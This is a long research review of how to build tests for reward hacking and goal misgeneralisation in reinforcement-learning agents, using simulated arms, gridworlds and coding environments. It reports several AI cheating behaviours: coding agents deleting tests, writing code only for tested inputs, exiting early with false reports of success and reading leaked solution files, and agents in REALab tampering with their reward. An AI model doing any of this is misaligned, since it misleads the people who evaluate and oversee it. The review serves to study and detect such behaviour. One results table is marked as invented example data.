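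Experts classed 21.3% of 2,156 episodes as hacking. The detectors found 81.7% of those, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were ones the experts had also classed as hacking. These figures measure agreement with the experts, and choosing a different objective could have changed them for the same episodes.

Shihab and colleagues also report more hacking in Atari games (28.7%) than in MuJoCo tasks (16.2%), and attribute the Atari figure to discrete actions. But the two sets of tasks also differ in their observations, rewards and objectives. The traffic experiment of Pan and colleagues is better evidence, because in it finer control alone lowered the true return.

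A planted hack avoids the need for a panel because the true return is the standard reward without the bonus. The test does not depend on whether the standard reward was a sensible goal, which remains an open question.

### A low score may mean a lost skill

Reward hacking lowers the true return, but so does anything that keeps an agent from learning. In the clearest example, the modified Ant, Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing the bonus may have kept the agent from learning to run.

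Defences can also lower the score. In HalfCheetah, the defended agents scored slightly lower on average than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues think that the defence sometimes rejected harmless experiences, or that restarting the episode after each rejection disrupted learning, neither of which would be hacking.

The best way to tell reward hacking from a failure to learn is to count how often the agent triggers the bonus. An ant with a low true return that triggers it in most episodes has found the hack, and one that hardly ever triggers it has failed to learn. Some cases will still be mixed, because an ant can move badly and hack its reward at the same time. A single trigger in Ant is worth at least 4,000 points, so an ant that lunges forward, collects one bonus and falls over may outscore one that runs well for a whole episode.

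### The agent has to find the hack, but not at once

A task cannot test for reward hacking if no agent finds the loophole. It is also hard to use if every agent finds the loophole immediately, because a defence then has no period of honest behaviour from which to learn the task. This second problem arose in the gridworlds of Opryshko and colleagues, where undirected exploration quickly led to the hacks. To collect clean data, they had to build a safe version of each gridworld with the loophole removed.

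Reacher has the opposite problem, since the agent typically discovers the button only when a target happens to lie there. Whether the test works therefore depends on the size of the button's region. A training run lasts 200,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes. If the region covered 1% of the area where targets appear, about 40 episodes would have a target in it. If it covered 0.01%, about two-thirds of runs would have no such episode, and an undefended agent would look safe in those runs by luck.

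Researchers could reduce the role of luck by placing one recorded experience of the hack in every agent's memory. Opryshko and colleagues suggest tuning their defence in a similar way, by inserting an artificial experience that changes the best policy and counting how many updates the agent needs to learn from it. But a test that supplies the hack no longer measures how likely an agent is to find it by itself.

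### How much harm counts as hacking

An agent may exploit a faulty reward a little and still do most of what its designers wanted. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that any definition of reward hacking therefore needs a threshold for the true return. They take the threshold from a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task before anyone optimises the proxy. In the traffic task, the base policy is a standard model of human driving.

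Their definition has two conditions. First, the proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. This excludes absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which would also lower the true return but which nobody would choose in good faith. Second, the policy trained on the proxy must have a lower true return than the base policy:

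J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J is the expected return, R the true reward and π the trained policy. The table gives the median true returns over five seeds. The tomato gridworld is a small watering task in which the agent can stand in a sprinkler and make every tomato look watered.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
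| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four, training on the proxy left the agent far below the base policy, so the verdict would be the same under any sensible threshold. The verdict is less clear for the simulated bodies. In HalfCheetah, the agent gets the planted bonus only at speeds above 6, and the true reward is mostly speed, so an agent that keeps collecting the bonus has a much higher true return than one that moves at random. This would not count as hacking if the base policy were random movement, but it probably would if the base policy were a well-trained runner.

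The threshold also affects how common hacking appears to be. Shihab and colleagues rated 82% of their cases as low or medium in severity. Counting only the more severe ones would reduce their overall rate from 21.3% of episodes to about 4%.

Pan and colleagues left ambiguous policies out of the test sets for their detectors. One of the researchers had labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true return with those of other policies. Excluding the ambiguous ones made the labels more reliable but also made detection easier. Reporting each policy's true return instead of a label, next to the returns of the base policy and the oracle, lets readers apply their own cut-off.

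### A change to an image can do two things

In an image-based task, researchers usually have to alter the picture to find out which of two features an agent relies on. The change may separate the features, but it may also make the picture so unfamiliar that the network no longer processes it properly.

*HackAtari* (2024) offers altered versions of Atari games, such as a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the original games scored lower in slightly changed ones. In MsPacman, rearranging the walls reduced the score, and *HackAtari* concludes that the agents had been following a remembered pattern instead of navigating. This is plausible, but a network that misreads an unfamiliar maze would also score lower, so the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

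A purely visual change can also make a defence less reliable. In a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment square, which reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The true return always includes the penalty. When Opryshko and colleagues raised the number of supervisors shown from one to ten, their defence rejected the hack less consistently, although the task's rules had not changed. The networks' reward predictions had become inaccurate. These agents observed lists of ones and zeros, and with camera images there are many more ways for a change to have side effects.

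Researchers can check for poor perception with a matched control, a second change that alters the picture about as much but leaves the right behaviour the same, such as repainting the walls instead of moving the target. If the agent fails after the original change but succeeds after the control, poor perception is a less likely explanation for the failure. The control can't rule it out, though, because it is hard to say when two changes to a picture are equally large.

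### Bugs that nobody planted

Researchers can subtract a planted bonus from the return, but not the effect of a bug they don't know about. Suppose a simulated cheetah gained speed from an error in the physics, as Karl Sims's swimming creatures did. Its true return would rise, because the true reward is mostly speed. The oracle agent could learn the same trick, in which case comparing the two agents would not reveal it.

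The stationary plane in Riverraid shows how the two kinds of flaw can combine. The simulator bug helped the agent only under the pacifist reward, because a plane that never moved would have gained nothing under the game's own score.

Watching the oracle agent is an easy way to check whether the standard reward or the simulator can be exploited. The oracle never receives the planted bonus, so any strange trick it learns must come from one of those two. Its score would not reveal the trick, because an oracle that used one would still score excellently.

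### A planted hack may be too easy to block

A test can rank defences only if some of them fail it. The three modified MuJoCo tasks are poorly suited to this, because freezing a reward model before the agent found the bonus was enough to match the oracle in all three.

In Reacher, a program might block the hack simply by discarding every positive reward, because the standard reward can never rise above zero and any positive reward must come from the button. The bonuses in Ant and HalfCheetah stand out almost as clearly, so a defence that succeeds on these tasks may only have detected a very large reward.

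Some differences also don't show up in the averages. In Ant, the agents trained on the frozen model had about the same average true return as the defended agents, but they collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward, including the bonus. Most of the evidence that the full defence is better comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds with a frozen reward model ended below the worst oracle seed.

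Simple rules worked less well in Box Moving, another gridworld, where the agent should push a box upwards but a square at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. Opryshko and colleagues tried discarding every experience whose reward differed greatly from the prediction. This also removed useful experiences, and the agent did not reach the best performance. The physics tasks could be made harder in the same way, with a smaller bonus that overlaps with the rewards for legitimate progress. Any new defence should also have to beat the frozen model, which takes almost no effort to try.

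### The cost of enough runs

Opryshko and colleagues' defence trains and tests two copies of the agent whenever a reward is surprising. The average times for one seed on one-eighth of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, were as follows.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes |

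Ten defended HalfCheetah seeds take about 45 hours to run one after another, compared with 11 hours for ordinary agents. A search for rare behaviour among 512 agents, like the one by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, would take about 97 days with defended HalfCheetah agents on the same hardware.

Researchers therefore use few seeds. *HackAtari* used three, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, while Laidlaw and colleagues used five and Opryshko and colleagues used ten. If a hack appears in one run in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is 27% with three seeds and 65% with ten. Training on images takes more computation, because the simulator has to draw every frame and the network has to process thousands of pixel values instead of a short list of numbers.

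Some defences also need a world model. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues trained a small one on 50 episodes of random movement, and the defence worked as well with it as with the true environment. They leave accurate world models for more complex tasks to future work. In an image-based task, a world model that works on pixels would have to predict whole images.

In their version of the tomato gridworld, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The defence worked only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. A model that predicted only the agent's observations would have predicted a fully watered garden. For a robot with one camera, the equivalent would be a model that tracks the object even when the hand blocks the view, but an ordinary dataset of camera images does not record where the object is at those moments.

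The running time is the easier part to reduce. Checking only surprising rewards already saves a good deal of time, and the researchers expect that storing results and simulating several attempts at once would save more. Smaller tasks, such as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, reduce the running time most.

### Gridworlds and text tasks

Most of these obstacles are smaller in a gridworld. The agent needs no skill at moving, so it has little skill to lose. A garden of 5 by 7 squares with ten tomatoes, each wet or dry, has at most 35 × 2¹⁰ = 35,840 states. A computer can list them all and calculate the best policy for the true reward and for the proxy. Researchers then know whether the hack is the best policy for the proxy, and how much it lowers the true return.

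Gridworlds can also reveal differences between defences that look alike in other environments. Laidlaw and colleagues used a common defence that penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the oracle's policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. When they derived mildly random policies from the agents' value estimates, such a strength existed for all ten seeds in Absent Supervisor and for none in the other three gridworlds. When the policies nearly always took the best action, the result for Box Moving rose from none to four or six seeds in ten, depending on the form of the penalty. So even in gridworlds, the ranking depends on details of the set-up. Gridworlds also reveal little about the effects of noisy sensors or clumsy movement, which are the reasons for testing in a physics simulator.

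Text and coding tasks have a different advantage because a program can record every command. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted forbidden files in text games and logged each time a language model read or altered one. In a typical coding task, the agent receives an old copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and hidden tests decide its reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known hacks, including deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and exiting early with a report of success. The project's version history may also contain the real solution.

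Deleting a test leaves a record, but code written only for the tested inputs breaks no access rule, so a check for edited test files would miss it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore combined that check with extra hidden tests and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

With planted hacks, this kind of logging also works in physics simulators, because a program can record when the hand enters the button's region or when the contact force passes 400. However, many of the physical hacks described earlier were odd ways of moving, such as growing tall and falling over. A program can record the positions, but it can't count these hacks until someone has recognised them.

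Coding environments also have unplanned flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run with language-model agents. The developers audited the environments beforehand, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. One environment exposed the real solution through the project's history, and another included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The developers could find such leaks by reading what the agents had done. In a physics simulator, they would have had to interpret thousands of joint positions or watch the videos.

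### What later researchers kept from the 2022 set

Pan and colleagues' 2022 environments became a common test set for reward hacking, but later studies left out Riverraid, the only one with images. Pan and colleagues' own detection benchmark had used only the traffic and COVID tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues kept traffic, COVID and blood glucose, and added the tomato gridworld and the training of a language model on a learned reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) used the same five. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used all but the language model task, and in their summary table they credit all four to the 2022 study, although the gridworld dates from 2017.

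Two 2026 papers also use the three surviving tasks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses them to test methods for writing rewards. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* uses them, with the 2022 rewards, as examples of real-world control.

Riverraid was probably dropped because neither of its faulty rewards led to misalignment as networks grew, so a defence would have had little to prevent. Other Atari games might have been better tests. Pan and colleagues mention earlier reports of agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist going in circles to collect a small reward repeatedly. They also suggest that better sensors, such as sharper cameras, should make an agent more capable and so more likely to exploit a flaw in its reward. But they tested this in the COVID task, by varying how many people in the simulated population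 took a test. As testing increased, the proxy return showed no clear trend and the true return fell slightly. The remaining tasks have no images, so nobody can use them to repeat the experiment with image quality.

Some tests for reward hacking still use continuous control, in a limited form. In the version of the traffic task used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the agent observes 50 numbers and sets ten real-valued controls. In the glucose task, it sets a single real-valued dose. Neither task involves a body with joints, unlike the modified Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah.

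Later studies also swapped the glucose task's proxy and true goal. In the original 2022 study, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true goal was low cost. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true goal and cost the proxy, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The newer version is easier to defend, since few people would accept dangerous blood sugar to save money on insulin. But a policy that protects the patient at high cost counts as misaligned in the original study and as a success in the later ones, so results from before and after the switch cannot be pooled.

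## How to build an environment that tests for a wrong goal

Most of the parts of a good test for goal misgeneralisation already exist, but they are spread across many studies. The left-trained arm is simple enough to show how they fit together. In this version, the arm receives only images from an overhead camera, and its target is a red disc. During training, the disc is always 15 centimetres to the left of the base, but the arm starts from a random pose, so it has to learn to steer. The reward is the standard one for Reacher, which is correct wherever the disc is.

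### Score both goals from the simulator's state

Designers should write both goals as formulas before training starts. The intended goal already has one. The proxy uses the same formula with the left-hand spot p in place of the target:

r_proxy = −‖h − p‖ − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂²)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their mouse this way, using a proxy reward that they did not use in training. Both formulas use positions from the simulator, so the images cannot distort the scores.

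With the target 15 centimetres to the right of the base, the true and proxy returns show roughly where the hand stayed. Ignoring effort and travel time, a hand at the target gets a true return of 0 and a proxy return of −15, while a hand at the old spot gets a true return of −15 and a proxy return of 0. A hand resting at the base gets −7.5 on both, and an arm that moves erratically further out gets less than −7.5 on both.

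Averages can mislead, though, because an arm that goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half also averages −7.5 on both. It is safer to classify each episode first. Here, an episode counts for the intended goal if the hand stays within 3 centimetres of the target for the last 10 of the 50 steps, for the proxy if it stays that close to the old spot for those steps, and for neither otherwise.

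Moving the target does not always separate the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze generator sometimes walled the cheese off or put it back in the corner by chance, and such mazes do not discourage the proxy. For the arm, designers should leave out targets that are beyond its reach or within 6 centimetres of the old spot, where the two scoring circles would overlap.

### Choose how often the goals separate in training

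If the disc is always on the left during training, the result depends only on inductive bias. Including a few training episodes with the disc elsewhere makes the test fairer, because the arm then loses reward for following the proxy, and the test shows whether it learns from that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the failure still occurred in their mazes when levels that penalised the proxy made up a small share of training.

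For the arm, separate training runs could use 0, 4, 40 or 400 such episodes in every 4,000. Fixing the number is better than drawing it at random, since one seed might otherwise do better only because it drew more of these episodes. The range of new positions should also stay the same across runs. Shah and colleagues corrected their CoinRun agents with coins that never lay far from the usual place, so where the target moves may matter as much as how often it moves.

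### Test episodes and controls

In the main test, the disc lies to the right of the base. A wider test places the disc at about a hundred positions across the arm's reach and plots the result for each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted their mouse's results this way, using 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. The plot showed positions where even a fairly robust mouse missed the cheese, which an average would have hidden.

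Moving the disc also changes the image, so the test needs matched controls. In one control, the red disc stays on the left and a grey disc of the same size appears on the right. If the arm fails to reach the left, the unfamiliar image probably disrupted it. In a second control, there is no disc. No behaviour is correct there, but the episodes show whether an empty left-hand spot is enough to disrupt the movement.

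To check that the arm can move in the right half of its range, designers can run a control test that keeps the disc on the left and starts the hand on the right. This does not show that the arm can stop there. To check that, they can use Shah and colleagues' test, which briefly trains a copy of the arm's policy further.

Building in the skill from the start might remove the failure that the test is meant to find. For instance, adding training episodes with a blue disc that may lie on either side would teach the skill, but it would also favour policies that use the disc's position. Xing and colleagues' "bridge" demonstrations removed a robot's shortcut in much the same way.

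### Comparison agents

An agent can reach the right object by accident, so Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents reached coins they couldn't see. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* shows how large this effect can be. Its ordinary agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

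For the arm, the equivalent is a blind arm, trained and tested with the disc painted out of every image. It can still do well in training, where the disc never moves. Its test runs show how an arm behaves when it goes left regardless of the disc, including how often the hand crosses the target on the way.

A second comparison shows the best result one can expect. In tests for reward hacking, this comparison is with an oracle agent, which trains on the true reward. The left-trained arm already does that, so the comparison here is with an arm trained with the disc anywhere, which has to include the left. In the keys task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained only on levels that separated the goals did badly on ordinary levels, which they had not seen in training.

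The same set-up can test for reward hacking if designers add a button like the one Opryshko and colleagues put in Reacher. This should be a separate experiment, because the button makes the reward faulty. It also needs a version in which the bonus is harmless, for example one that gives 50 for holding the hand on the target. An agent that collects this bonus is doing the intended task, and a defence that blocks the bonus is only reacting to large rewards. Opryshko and colleagues included such a version in their box-moving gridworld but not in MuJoCo. In the gridworld, their defence correctly let every experience through.

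### Write down the verdict's conditions first

Researchers who choose their thresholds after seeing the results can nearly always find one that gives a tidy answer. The literature offers little guidance on where to set them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that neither Shah and colleagues nor Langosco and colleagues give a formal reference value for poor performance.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration, a public record of the design made before the data exist. Rerunning such an experiment is easy, so a researcher can try many versions and report only one, which readers would struggle to detect. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a study of an AI agent system, is an example of the practice. Its designs fixed the seeds, main outcomes, rival outcomes, analyses and rules for discarding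 runs before anyone wrote the code for the interventions.

For the arm, the record might call a result goal misgeneralisation if four conditions hold:

- The arm settles at the old spot in at least half of the test episodes.
- It settles at the target at most 10 percentage points more often than the blind arm does.
- It still succeeds in at least 80% of the grey-disc episodes.
- With a little practice, a copy learns right-hand targets much faster than a new arm.

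These numbers are judgement calls, and "much faster" would need a number too. The record should also list the training seeds, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones that went wrong.

### A worked result

The figures below are invented. Each row covers 100 episodes with one trained arm. When the disc is on the left, reaching it satisfies both goals.

| Arm and episodes (invented data) | Intended goal only | Proxy goal only | Both goals | Neither |
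|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A, disc on the right | 3 | 78 | – | 19 |
| Arm A, disc on the left, grey disc on the right | – | – | 93 | 7 |
| Arm B, disc on the right | 3 | 42 | – | 55 |
| Arm B, disc on the left, grey disc on the right | – | – | 45 | 55 |
| Blind arm, disc on the right | 2 | 94 | – | 4 |
| Arm trained with the disc anywhere, disc on the right | 94 | 1 | – | 5 |

Arms A and B reach the moved target equally rarely, so a benchmark that counted only successes would score them the same, but the controls show that they differ. A new object on the right barely affects arm A, which suggests that it goes to the old spot because it learned to go there. If its copy also learns right-hand targets quickly, arm A meets all four conditions.

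Arm B fails in more than half of the episodes even when the correct movement has not changed, so much of its failure is probably due to a loss of skill. It may also have the wrong goal, because it chose the old spot in 42 of the 45 test episodes where it settled at either place. Under the conditions set beforehand, the verdict on arm B is "undecided", and the sensible next step is to train it on more varied images and test it again.

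The log should also record which of the two circles the hand enters first, a measure like the grounding rate that Fang and colleagues used for robot policies. This would catch an arm that heads left and then corrects itself. Full positions are also worth recording, because they can show a split between two targets that a single success rate cannot. When Fang and colleagues plotted where a robot closed its gripper in 50 trials, the grasps under a new instruction clustered around both the requested object and the old one.

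### How many episodes

If an arm succeeds in a share p of n independent episodes, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 episodes and a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points either way. With 10 episodes at the same rate, it is about 30 points. With 100 episodes and a rate near 90%, it is about 6 points. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, also reports the 10-point and 30-point margins, and recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks.

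Comparing two policies takes fewer episodes if both face the same starting poses and target positions, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points at conventional power. This applies when the policies get different results in about 30% of the pairs, and the test needs more pairs if they disagree more often.

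The survey adds that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. The same applies to places. A hundred episodes with the disc at one right-hand spot provide a lot of evidence about that spot but not much about the rest of the arm's reach.

### Why the seed is the unit

All of this concerns one trained arm. A claim about a training method is about the arms it tends to produce, and each training run produces only one. Suppose ten runs with different seeds produce seven arms that go to the old spot in 95% of episodes and three that do so in 5%. The average is 68%. With 1,000 episodes per arm, treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give a margin of error of about 1 point, but the margin calculated from the ten arms' averages is about 31 points. Running more episodes per arm would hardly reduce that margin, since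 almost all the variation is between arms.

If a rival method produces three left-going arms in ten instead of seven, the apparent improvement may be due to chance. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference this large requires about 24 seeds per method.

Some researchers recommend more seeds. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tested how often the usual confidence intervals contain the true value when algorithms are compared across many environments. It concludes that these intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 runs, and recommends reporting intervals instead of single numbers. A wrong-goal test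 can often use fewer seeds if nearly every arm trained with one method goes left and nearly every arm trained with the other goes right, but designers can't know in advance whether that will happen.

The word "seed" also causes confusion, because it can refer to training or to testing. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) tested robot policies with ten seeds of 30 episodes per task on one benchmark, but these seeds set the starting conditions of the test, not of training. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread across training seeds separately from the uncertainty of each policy's test, which is the clearest way to do it, though it used only three training seeds. Not all work is this careful. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, cites an audit which found that many reported improvements on LIBERO were not statistically significant.

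Agents being compared need the same number of seeds and the same tuning effort. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists the choice of settings and experimenter bias among common sources of error. If a researcher tunes a new method for weeks but runs the baseline with its default settings, any difference in their results mostly reflects the tuning.

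### Hack-verifiable environments

Designers of reward hacking tests can build in a flaw that a program can monitor, which reduces disagreement over what an agent was doing. Roth and colleagues call the result a hack-verifiable environment. They place a layer of software, the wrapper, between the agent and an ordinary task. The wrapper passes on the agent's actions, makes some new actions available, and checks every action against a list of planted hacks. Each hack is a rule h that returns 1 if a given action in a given situation uses the flaw, and 0 if not.

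In their text games, the wrapper adds a small file system. One file holds the solution, and opening it sets off the flag. Other flaws are in the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the altered program lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one. The researchers report a hack rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent used any planted flaw, and the agent's win rate in the games where it used none. The win rate helps show whether an agent that cheats could have won without cheating, but the models cheated more on harder games, so the games without cheating were probably easier on average.

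Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the idea to 89 practical computing tasks. A script copied each task's solution and tests into a folder that the agent could open, and file watchers logged every access. The paper describes the method as "sound but not complete". It is sound because it flags a run only if the agent opened or changed a planted file, and incomplete because it misses any cheating that doesn't touch the folder. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on cheating of all kinds.

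A flag records what the agent did but not why. One model read the test file, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. Others may open a file out of something like curiosity, or trigger a faulty rule by mistake.

### From files to physics and pixels

The button in Reacher is close to a hack-verifiable flaw because the simulator tracks the hand's exact position, but several things would have to change to make it one.

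A hack like opening a file is a single action, but no single torque is a hack, so the rule h would have to check a stretch of the simulator's history, such as 15 consecutive steps with the hand in the region. It must also use the true positions rather than the image, because the arm may block the view of the hand. It should exclude episodes in which the target lies on the button, since holding the hand there is then correct.

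An agent is also more likely to press a button by accident than to open a file by accident, because a swinging arm can brush against the button. Designers can require the agent to hold the button down for longer, and compare its number of presses with that of an agent that never receives the bonus. If the button is visible, they also need a control with a painted button that does nothing, because the new object alone might disrupt an agent that works from images.

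Roth and colleagues assume that the original task has no flaws, and warn that their method is poorly suited to tasks that already have bugs. Physics simulators often have such bugs. Any behaviour the method flagged would still be real hacking, but the true amount could be much higher than the count. There is also no simple script for converting many control tasks at once, because a walking task has no solution file to leak, whereas every computing task in the benchmark came with a solution and tests in a standard place.

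Every task has a reward, and *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) builds it into the simulated physics. The agent explores a three-dimensional world in first-person view and collects apples. It receives its reward through two blocks on the floor, and the distance between them along one axis encodes the reward's value. If the agent pushes a block, the value changes. The program compares the value written to the blocks with the value the agent then reads, so it can measure any tampering exactly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which ran experiments on the platform, explains that moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

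An ordinary reward-learning agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone. A third agent, which chose each action for its immediate rating, mostly gathered apples but picked up a block whenever it came close to one. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so they recommend comparing an agent's tampering and true return with those of a baseline agent.

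REALab shows that an environment can combine a detectable flaw with physics and images. But its agent steers a figure around a room and does not have to coordinate joints. For Reacher, one could store the reward in a sliding bead within the arm's reach, so that tampering would require coordinating the arm's joints to move the bead.

### The objection that planted flaws are unrealistic

Designers tend to plant flaws that are easy to describe and detect, but the flaws that cause trouble in practice are the ones nobody noticed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 computing tasks with unplanned flaws and 3,632 recordings of models exploiting them. The exploits range from faking a program's output to replacing system files, and each is specific to its task. An agent that ignores a planted flaw, such as a folder of leaked solutions, might still do any of these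 things.

Results across benchmarks show that a model's readiness to use one kind of hack is a poor guide to its readiness to use another. In the Terminal Bench study, GLM-5.2 used the planted hacks most often of four models. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, it cheated least, though all four cheated in at least 78% of tasks. On EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of tasks. These results seem to support the objection, but ImpossibleBench is artificial too, so they don't show that planted flaws in particular are misleading.

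Researchers can use planted flaws to test whether a detector works, because they know the right answer in each case. A detector that misses a planted hack is unlikely to catch subtler ones, and one that catches it still needs to be tested on recordings like those in *Terminal Wrench*. To find out how often agents cheat in practice, researchers need natural flaws, and they should not estimate this from the hack rate in a planted test.

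The objection has less force against tests for a wrong goal, because their designers plant a coincidence rather than a flaw, and such coincidences often arise naturally. Agents trained on CoinRun learned to run right, and robot datasets tied tasks to camera positions, though nobody intended either. A disc that is always on the left is cruder than most natural examples but works in the same way. The test can still reveal only proxies that someone thought to separate from the goal, so here too a clean result does not prove that the agent learned the right goal.

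### Simulators to build on

Reacher in MuJoCo is the obvious environment to start with, since it needs only a fixed target, a camera and a second score. It has a single target and no other objects, so it can test whether the agent has learned to reach a place rather than the target, but any other test requires adding objects by hand.

The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues have almost everything else on the list, including proxy scores, an exact best return, and level generators that control how often the goals call for different behaviour. They lack camera images and a body for the agent to control.

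*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to combining the two. It generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. It offers continuous actions and image observations, and its graphical level editor would let a designer build an arm with a green hand and keep the blue target on the left. Training an agent took about a thirtieth of the time needed with Box2D, an older physics engine.

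Kinetix has no proxy scores, and its published experiments used on–off actions and lists of objects, not images. Many of its random levels are impossible to solve. Its method for avoiding them would be a poor choice here, because it would also discard the levels that could correct an agent with a wrong goal. The method favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always goes left has p = 0 whenever the target is on the right, so such a level gets the same value as an impossible one.

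Matthews and colleagues point out that Brax, another fast simulator, cannot run differently built bodies in one batch. This hardly matters for an experiment with hundreds of copies of the same arm.

Robot suites offer realistic images and movements. LIBERO-CF, from Fang and colleagues, records which object the gripper touches and whether the robot completes the old task or the new one. *RoboLab* has a wide range of tabletop tasks. Both are mainly used to test policies already trained on large robot datasets, so the experimenter has little control over how often the intended and wrong goals led to different behaviour in training. A researcher could train a smaller policy from scratch on chosen demonstrations, as Xing and colleagues did in LIBERO, but would then have to check that the policy is skilled enough for its failures to be evidence about its goal.
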